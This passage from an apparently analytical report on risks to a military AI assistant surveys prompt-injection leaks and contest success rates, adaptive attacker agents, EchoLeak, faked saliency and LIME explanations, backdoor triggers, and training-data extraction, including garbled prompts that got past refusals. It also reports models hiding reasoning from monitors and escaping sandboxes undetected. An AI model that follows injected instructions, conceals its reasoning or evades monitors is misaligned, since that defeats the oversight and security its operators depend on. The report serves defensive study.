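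If the assistant follows that text, it searches the officer's files for, say, a fuel order and a leave roster, and sends their contents to the enemy in a message or web request. It then writes the summary, so the officer sees an ordinary answer. The access log shows the officer's account opening files it is allowed to open.

The leak requires access to private files, exposure to outside text and a way to send data out, so removing any one of these prevents it. A secret network with no internet connection removes the most obvious way to send data out, but the assistant might still copy text from one compartment into a document that people outside that compartment can read.

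### Public contests

Much of the best evidence on success rates comes from contests that offer prizes for breaking models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about 3.4%. The paper's success rates by type of attack are higher, evidently because they use a narrower count of attempts. Direct attacks, in which the attacker talks to the model, succeeded 5.7% of the time, and indirect attacks, in which the instructions arrive in other material, succeeded 27.1% of the time. For breaches of confidentiality, the rates were 7.8% for direct attacks and 29.8% for indirect ones. On a selected subset of the challenges, the success rate approached 100% for most models within ten tries.

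*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini took the attacker's action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer met the concealment requirement in roughly half of those, so a normal-looking answer is weak evidence that a model has not been manipulated.

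Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants did not run out of working attacks. Dziemian and colleagues nevertheless regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because contestants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. An enemy writing text for Lantern to read would have neither advantage, but could practise on a similar commercial model, since armed forces use such models through portals like GenAI.mil. The 44 attacks in the contest's benchmark that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

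### Repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1% success rate and 100 tries, this gives

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A model that resists 99% of attacks fails at least once in 100 independent attempts about 63% of the time. An attacker can also make many attempts at once by sending the same email to 1,000 officers. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one officer's assistant follows the email's instructions is again about 63%.

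Real tries are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula would predict 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The actual rates are lower probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others, so most of the later tries are on the difficult ones.

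The success rate of attacks also depends heavily on the type of task. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 tries in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% within 200 tries. A brigade would need to know the rate for the task its assistant does.

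### Attackers who adapt

Many published defences did well only against fixed lists of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve of them with attacks that adapted to each defence. Attack success rates rose from almost zero to over 90%, according to a summary in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The increase was smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). On a model with four billion weights, the highest success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

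Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built a stronger attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes. The group had up to 320 tries at each of 100 invented scenarios. To succeed, the agents had to make the target model take one particular action unrelated to its task, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a tutor. When Gemini 4 Argon powered the agents, they succeeded in 34 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon itself and in 90 to 99 against each of six other models.

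Within the first 150 tries, the agents succeeded in 13 scenarios against Argon. They succeeded in 21 of the remaining 87 scenarios over the next 170 tries, so their chance of success per try rose, presumably because they learned from their failures. Three weaker Gemini models had no success as attackers against Argon in 150 tries. The measured success rate of attacks therefore depends on the attacker as well as the target, and it could rise for an unchanged assistant when better attacking models appear.

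The test probably overstates the danger in one respect, because most of the actions were harmless and a model might have refused harmful ones. The team also switched off the defences that Google places around its Gemini models. In a smaller test with those defences on, a different attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries.

### The rates developers publish

*OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports OpenAI figures that show the same gap between direct and indirect attacks as the 2025 contest. Against Sol, the most capable version, 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded, compared with about 0.05% of direct ones.

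Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives results for fixed attacks and for an attacker program trained on the test scenarios. The table lists some of these results alongside those of Kurakin and colleagues.

| Target | Attack | Tries | Success within those tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Fixed, from contests | 15 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Fixed, from contests | 15 | 4.8% |
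| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Fixed, from contests | 15 | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Trained on the scenarios, coding only | 200 | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with injection detectors | Trained on the scenarios, coding only | 200 | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Adaptive agents | 320 | 94% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Adaptive agents | 320 | 34% |

The table lists Gemini 3.7 Flash at both 9.2% and 94%. These figures come from different scenarios as well as different attackers, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from adaptation. Still, a buyer who saw only the lower figure would be badly misled. Anthropic calls its trained attacker a stress test because real attackers rarely know the target system so well and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

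Figures from different dates are also hard to compare. In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 tries for Opus 5, compared with 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, Opus 5's rate was 4.8%, after Anthropic added new scenarios and attacks and changed the test conditions.

A separate filter for hacking requests caused the 95% result for Fable 5.1 by passing about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through that model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Testing Fable 5.1 alone would not have revealed that one safeguard had undermined another.

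### EchoLeak

The researchers chose the scenarios in these tests, so a flaw in a deployed product is a useful check on their results. In 2025 the company Aim Security found such a flaw, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can search an organisation's emails and documents. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the attack began with an email from an outsider. Copilot retrieved the email while working for its user and followed the instructions in it. It then collected other internal data and put them into a web request that the attacker could observe.

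EchoLeak did not require the victim to click on anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that also used an email to collect private data, but the user had to click a link before the data left. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and reported no known use of it against customers.

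EchoLeak confirms that an attack using planted text to leak data could work from start to finish in a widely sold product. It was a single demonstration by skilled researchers, so it does not provide a success rate. No victims are known, but that is weak evidence that there were none. In ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that OpenAI fixed in August 2025, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's monitoring might have recorded nothing.

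### Training the model or limiting its permissions

Training a model to resist commands injected into documents inconveniences the user little, because the assistant can still do everything it did before. It may sometimes ignore a genuine order, but the main drawback is that some attacks still succeed, which is also true of detectors that inspect incoming text. In the coding test, detectors cut the success rate per try against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but with 200 tries the attacker still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without detectors.

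Adding a check on outgoing actions appears to help more. When Anthropic combined its detectors with a program that blocks dangerous actions, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 web-browsing scenarios with ten tries each. Without these safeguards, 2.64% of tries succeeded. However, the attacks were developed against an older model, so they were not adapted to the safeguards.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker in more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail was a filter in ordinary software that checked each answer before the user received it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The test used secrets planted in advance, which suit such a filter well. A filter that recognises a reworded description of a planned troop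 movement would be much harder to write.

David C recommends limiting what the system can do, using ordinary software that the model cannot override. He cites a rule that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not then open private files, whatever the email said. The rule's author admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

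This would make Lantern much less useful, because its purpose is to compare public posts with secret reports. Engineers could limit the loss by having one model with no access to files read the public text and pass on only fixed fields, such as a place, a date and a number of vehicles. The assistant would still lose details that don't fit the fields. Removing the assistant's ability to send messages and fetch web pages would be a smaller loss, since an officer who only wants a summary needs neither.

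Both measures prevent leaks better than they prevent inaccurate answers. An assistant that cannot send anything can still follow a hidden instruction to leave a unit out of its summary, and the fixed fields can still contain a false number of vehicles.

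## Experiments on whether explanations reveal tampering

An officer who suspects that a summary leaves out a unit, or that a map lacks a launcher, can ask the system to explain its output. A detector can return a heat map, which colours each part of a picture by how much it affected the result. A language model can write out its reasoning. Whether an explanation exposes tampering depends on whether it accurately describes how the model reached its result (researchers call this faithfulness), whether it shows that someone has interfered, and whether it helps the officer decide.

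An explanation can be faithful without revealing tampering. Suppose an enemy plants a false report in Lantern's store, and the language model writes that a bridge is closed, citing that report. The explanation accurately gives the basis for the model's answer, but it doesn't show the officer that the report is forged. Similarly, if an intruder deletes a launcher from the map after the detector has found it, even a perfect explanation of the detector's output looks normal.

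### Heat maps that ignore the model

The simplest heat map uses the same slopes as a white-box evasion attack. If S(x) is the model's score for "launcher", the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

which gives the change in the score when each pixel gets slightly brighter. These maps look speckled, so researchers developed tidier variants. Guided backpropagation computes the slopes but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Grad-CAM works with larger regions of the picture, using the network's last convolutional layer.

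In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the maps before and after. A map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network has learned. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps stayed the same on every network and data set, no matter how many layers they randomized.

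In another test, the team shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until they gave the shuffled label more than 95% of the time. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which made the network's answer look well founded.

Some methods multiply each slope by the pixel's brightness. In a picture of a white digit on black, the product is zero on every black pixel whatever the weights are, so the map always has the shape of the digit. An edge detector, which has no training, produced pictures much like some of the heat maps, so an analyst cannot judge a map by whether it looks sensible.

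*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the task. If a picture contains one object, a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation picked out the right one and passed the test. A method that fails the 2018 test is therefore not necessarily useless. Passing is only weak evidence that a method works, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both 2018 tests to finished detectors, and Lantern's engineers could do the same before relying on a heat map.

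Heat maps are also harder to use when a detector misses an object. A heat map explains an output, but a missed launcher has no box on the screen to explain, so the operator must first suspect a particular place.

### Changing the explanation but not the answer

These tests involved no adversary. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered pictures so that the heat map changed and the answer did not. They chose a target map hₜ and searched for a slightly altered picture x′ that made this sum small:

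‖h(x′) − hₜ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the heat map, g is the network's output and γ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term moves the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output close to its original value. The team ran the search on 100 random pictures for each of six explanation methods. The resulting maps closely resembled their targets, the changes to the pictures were hard to see, and the classification stayed the same every time. One of the new heat maps showed a line of text stating that the explanation had been manipulated.

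In the team's geometric account, a network's output can stay constant while its heat map changes sharply, just as someone walking along a contour line on a crumpled hillside stays at the same height while the direction of steepest descent can swing round within a few steps. The team proved that the map changes by at most βCd, where d is the distance moved along the contour, C depends on the network's weights, and β measures how sharp the network's bends are. Computing the explanation on a copy of the network with softened bends (a β of about 1) recovered the original maps. An attacker who knows about the softening can attack the softened copy, but this is substantially harder.

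An altered image is more useful to an enemy if it both fools the detector and produces a normal heat map. Xinyang Zhang and colleagues showed in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2020) that attackers can do both at once. Like Dombrowski's team, they edited digital images, so an attacker using this method would need access to the video link or the files. Their results don't show that a printed sheet on a roof could control a heat map as precisely.

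A dishonest supplier can instead change the model. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that such a supplier can manipulate explanations arbitrarily. Suppose a model's score is simply x₁, and that x₂ and x₃ are two pixels that are equal in every real picture. The supplier changes the score to

x₁ + 100(x₂ − x₃)

The bracket is zero on every real picture, so the model gives the same answers as before and no accuracy test detects the change. But the slopes are now 1, 100 and −100. The heat map therefore shows two bright pixels that never affect the answer on a real picture, while the pixel that determines the answer is a hundred times fainter.

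### Probing a model that recognises probes

LIME and SHAP do not need the weights. They alter an input many times, record the outputs and fit a simple model to the results. LIME makes altered copies x′ of an input x and looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(x′)[f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the model under examination, π gives more importance to copies close to x, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. The weights of g are the explanation. SHAP fits a similar model but sets the importance of each copy by a rule from game theory. This makes the features' contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction.

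*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) exploits the fact that the altered copies these methods use to probe a model often look nothing like real data. For example, a copy might describe a lorry with 2.7 axles. A dishonest supplier can therefore build a model that follows one rule for real records and a harmless one for the altered copies.

Suppose Lantern uses a bought-in program to decide which vehicle records an analyst can skip. The supplier wants it to clear every lorry belonging to one haulage firm. When the program recognises a probe, it clears vehicles seen in daylight instead. LIME sends four probes, with 1 meaning "yes" or "clear":

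| Firm's lorry | Daylight | Hidden rule | Program's answer to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the four probes count equally, the weight for the firm is the average answer for its lorries minus the average for other vehicles. If the program applied its hidden rule to the probes, this weight would be 1 − 0 = 1. With the answers the program gives LIME, it is ½ − ½ = 0, and the weight for daylight is 1. The analyst concludes that the program clears vehicles by time of day, but that night it clears the firm's lorries.

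Slack's team did this with records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida and a deliberately racist classifier that used only race. A second program learned to tell real records from altered ones. For one defendant, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, while its weight for an irrelevant feature the team made up went from 0 to 0.42. LIME ranked the made-up feature first for every defendant in the test set.

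SHAP was harder to fool. Race was no longer ranked as the most important feature for 84% of defendants, and for only 67% when the harmless rule used two made-up features. The version built to fool SHAP also didn't fully reproduce the racist classifier's decisions, agreeing with it on 91% of real defendants and on 75% of records in a second data set about crime.

A model disguised against LIME did not fool SHAP, so it helps somewhat if the owner uses a method the supplier did not expect. Researchers have also proposed methods meant to resist the attack, including *SHLIME* (2025). For Lantern's program, a better check is to compare how often it clears the firm's lorries with how often it clears similar lorries from other firms. This check needs no probes, and the disguise cannot hide a pattern in the real decisions. It fails against a backdoor with a rare trigger, because there is nothing to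 count until the enemy uses the trigger.

### Looking for a backdoor's trigger

Explanation methods have had some success at locating triggers. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes SentiNet, a 2020 method that uses a heat map to find a suspiciously important region, cuts it out and pastes it onto other pictures. If those pictures also get the wrong label, the region is probably a trigger or an adversarial patch. The pasting matters more than the heat map because a map that highlights a roof stripe could mean that the detector has learned a normal feature of army lorries. That would not explain why every vehicle with the stripe pasted onto it is labelled a "lorry".

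According to the survey, these methods can be highly effective against compact triggers that work on many pictures. They often miss triggers that spread across the picture or blend into it, and an attacker can also design a trigger to leave little trace in a heat map.

*CIS-BA* (2025) tested a backdoor in the detector YOLOv8 whose trigger is a spatial arrangement of several objects. Grad-CAM maps did not reveal the trigger's location or form. The paper proposes the attack, so the researchers had a strong incentive to choose a trigger that defeats existing defences. The result is still plausible, because a heat map can highlight individual vehicles but cannot show the distance between them.

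For language models, some researchers look for the trigger in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) starts from the comparison that helped in TrojAI, the difference ΔW between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted reference model. If fine-tuning taught the suspect to watch for a word, ΔW should act unusually strongly on that word. For a token v whose internal representation at some layer is hᵥ, the strength is roughly

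s(v) = ‖ΔW hᵥ‖

This number is nearly useless on its own, because fine-tuning the same original model tends to amplify the same words. The tokens that stood out in two unrelated clean models were similar, with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's strength is from its average in a few clean fine-tuned models. A token with a strength of 5 is six standard deviations above normal if clean models average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while a token with a strength of 9 is unremarkable if they average 9.

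A token that stands out in this way is not necessarily a trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) used a related method to rank 72,558 tokens for five kinds of planted backdoor. Its control model had trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but had no backdoor. For three of the five kinds, the trigger also ranked high in the control, so a word can rank high because the model trained on it, even if it activates nothing. If a model were fine-tuned on reports from Lantern's border, the names of local villages would presumably rank high, and an analyst would have to test each one to see whether it changed the model's behaviour.

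Explanation methods can help to establish how a trigger works once someone knows what it is. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies which internal features detect the trigger and which control the switch in backdoors that make a model switch languages. This could help an investigator after an incident, but it does not help a brigade that does not know the trigger.

### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. An officer, or a second model acting as a monitor, can read these steps. This looks like the most direct way to learn why the system gave its answer.

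In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

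A hint is quite similar to a planted sentence in a retrieved document. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 10% chance that such a sentence has changed an answer, and reads reasoning that mentions nothing odd. If tampered reasoning mentions the cause a quarter of the time and honest reasoning never raises a false alarm, the chance is still

0.1 × 0.75 / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 7.7%

So an innocent-looking chain of thought should hardly reassure the officer. One that mentions the planted sentence is far more informative.

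Other 2025 figures are much lower. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, by Arcuschin and colleagues, asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and measured how often they gave the same answer to both and justified it each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. These figures are compatible with Chen's because Arcuschin's team measured how often ordinary questions produce rationalised contradictions. Chen's team looked only at answers that something outside the question had already changed, so Chen's figure is the relevant one for someone who suspects tampering.

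Incomplete reasoning can still be a useful warning if the model cannot choose what to leave out. Until recently, models were bad at choosing. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports a study led by OpenAI that told 13 models to alter their reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words. Their success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI later found a success rate of 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra on reasoning of about a thousand tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only actions and no written reasoning.

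*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December technical report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening, some faster than the team expected. AISI defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). According to a Chinese news account of the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any working, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model with this ability can also reach a wrong conclusion without showing how it got there.

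Recent models also got better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use, which limits what the test shows about models that haven't been told to omit anything. That limit is less reassuring for prompt injection, because the attacker can supply the instruction.

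AISI also measured how often models escaped simulated sandboxes undetected when the monitor could see only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

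### Reading the model's internal activity

If the written reasoning is incomplete, the missing part may still be in the activations, the numbers a model computes between reading its input and producing its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn them into text. One copy of the model receives an activation h and writes a description z. Another copy gets only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both copies for making the error small:

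‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. A description that leaves out important information should make a poor rebuild. The full paper, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gives the share of variation in the activations that the rebuilt versions captured as 60–80%.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so the team starts the training with ordinary summaries of text and penalises the model for drifting too far from normal language. To check whether a description reflected something real, the team took one suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit", rewrote it to be about a mouse, and fed the resulting change back into Opus. About half the time, Opus then ended the couplet with a different word, usually "mouse"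 or "house".

The method has found real faults in training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. Nobody had planted these mismatches, but a poisoned data set could contain similar ones.

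Anthropic also ran a test closer to deliberate tampering. It trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and had an AI auditor try to find the motive. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when it had the descriptions but no access to the training data that had planted the motive. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading activations. The improvement is large, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts, even though the model's habits were visible in its ordinary answers. A backdoor that stays inactive until triggered would give an auditor less evidence.

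A different Anthropic method looks for internal concepts that could influence what a model writes later. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку*, a Russian news report on that research, describes the method's use on a model trained to sabotage code. Concepts such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were active even when the request was ordinary. If this held for backdoors in general, an owner could notice the tampering before the trigger appeared. However, the example is a single model, and its makers knew what they had trained it to do.

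Descriptions of activations can also be wrong. They sometimes mention details that were never in the text, which a reader can check. They may also be wrong about the model's reasons, and a reader has no way to check those claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details usually fit the general theme, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens were more often true. For Lantern, this would mean treating "the model is following an instruction in a document" as a lead and then looking for the instruction. The method also produces hundreds of tokens for each activation, so running it on every word would be impractical.

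In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that over the past year it had shifted its focus from complete explanations of neural networks to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives the decline of written reasoning as one reason for the shift, and notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. The team already runs monitors based on translating a model's internal activity into text, but finds the method too unreliable to be a main line of defence. An army would also need a model's weights to use such a tool, and it does not have the weights of a commercial model it reaches through a portal.

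### Whether explanations help people

*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, makes a good case for showing people explanations. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its results to 27 students who knew some machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of them trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The flaw was easy to see once the explanation pointed to it, and nobody had tried to disguise it.

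In later experiments, people made decisions with a model's advice, and the results were less encouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission test questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The person and the AI together were no more accurate with explanations than with only the recommendation and a confidence score.

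Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments with 3,800 people who estimated flat prices in New York. Participants who were shown the workings of a simple model could predict its output better, but they were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to look at. The explanation was completely faithful, since they saw the model's actual formula.

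In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced their reliance on wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice easy to check. When checking took about as much effort as solving the maze, people tended not to check.

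This favours giving Lantern's staff a link to the original intercept, or to the few seconds of video behind a mark on the map, rather than a paragraph of reasons. An officer can quickly check a video clip against the label "lorry" without relying on the model's explanation. However, an intruder on the radio link who substitutes old footage changes the evidence as well as the answer. An enemy who controls the text in a retrieved document can also try to influence the reasons the officer reads. All four experiments used honest explanations, so they do not show how often people would notice this.

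## Experiments on recovering secret data from trained models

A model that nobody has tampered with can still reveal its training data. Unlike prompt injection, which leaks documents that an assistant can open, this kind of leak comes from the model's weights, so it can continue after the owner has deleted the documents. The risk is greatest when a military trains a model on secret files, as envisaged in a Pentagon plan. An attacker may try to extract memorised text, find out whether a particular record was in the training data, reconstruct what the data looked like, or use the model's answers to copy it.

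### Memorised or merely predictable

A language model gives any continuation y₁, y₂, … of a prompt a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

q(y | prompt) = q(y₁ | prompt) × q(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × …

A model has memorised a passage if training on it has made the model much more likely to produce that passage than it would be from general knowledge of the language alone. An attacker can extract the passage only if the model is also likely enough to produce it within a realistic number of tries.

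Some apparent extractions are just good guesses. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the beginnings of Wikipedia passages to OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of passages in its training data, and for about 1.84% of comparable passages that it had never seen. Good guessing could therefore account for about 24% of the apparent extractions. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, to avoid this problem. Military secrets can be much shorter, but some are much harder to guess. If the prompt gives no clue, a model that has never seen a particular ten-digit grid reference has about one chance in ten billion of producing it, so ten correct digits would be strong evidence of memorization.

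A model can also memorise a passage that nobody could extract by prompting it. For 50-token passages from books, Cooper and colleagues calculated that a probability of generating the passage as low as 10⁻²⁷, or an average of about 0.29 per token, could be enough to show that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised it. Someone who has stolen the weights can calculate these probabilities and use them to confirm a guess about what the model memorised, so a captured model can reveal more than one that only answers questions.

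### Extraction from commercial models

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues showed that a black-box attacker could extract hundreds of verbatim training sequences from a language model, some of them rare and sensitive (*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT 3.5 to produce training text by asking it to repeat one word forever. The longest verbatim passage they extracted had slightly more than 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

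Ahmed and colleagues then tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025, again with black-box access. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team sent garbled versions of the request until one worked. They counted only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their best results for the first Harry Potter novel.

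| Model | Attempts to get past refusal | Share of book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less, and the attack failed on a novel published after the models were trained. The team mostly chose books it knew another model had memorised, so the table shows what is possible rather than the average risk. Newer models have since replaced all four. A famous novel appears online in many copies and quotations, while a secret report may exist in a single training file.

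An attacker can sometimes recover training data without knowing how the original text begins. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers sent 5,000 blank email headers to GPT-J-6B, an older public model. On average, the replies contained 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. Military reports also follow standard formats, so an enemy could probably find similar prompts. But the researchers had to check the addresses against the training data, because models readily generate plausible fake ones. An enemy without that data couldn't easily tell the real addresses from the fake ones.

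### Repetition, size and fine-tuning

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data. The share rises with the size of the model and with how often a sequence appears. Much of the text that can be extracted is routine because routine text is repeated often. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), the longest matches from three open models were largely software licences, standard notices, code and similar material. A military model might likewise reproduce standard headings and distribution lists most readily, though a distribution list can itself be sensitive.

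In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how repeating data in a fine-tuning set affects whether the model reproduces it. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to 75,000 other examples, repeating each address or number between 1 and 50 times. They then gave the fine-tuned model the words that had preceded each address or number and checked whether the answer contained it.

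With five repetitions, Llama-3.2-1B revealed 16.4% of the secrets, and with 20 it revealed 94.7%. Gemma-2-2B revealed 88.1% after ten, while Gemma-3-1B revealed almost none after ten and 61.7% after 50. Each repetition level used different secrets, so the secrets at some levels could have been easier to learn. A second test on Gemma-2-2B therefore used the same 50 secrets at every level. It recovered none after one appearance, 36% after five and 90% after ten.

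An agent's code name or a unit's radio frequency could easily appear in ten reports. The tested models have only one or two billion weights, and larger models tend to memorise more, so attackers may be able to recover secrets repeated fewer times from the models that armies use. However, the test assumed that the attacker knew the exact words before each secret.

The size of the fine-tuning set has a less straightforward effect. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a small set of pathology records reduced the amount of personal data researchers could recover, apparently because few details occurred often enough for the model to learn them, while fine-tuning on a synthetic data set increased it. A small set seems most dangerous when the same facts recur in it, or when engineers train on it many times because they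 have so little data.

### Finding out whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference requires the attacker to have the record already, such as an internal order that it suspects somebody has leaked to Lantern's owners.

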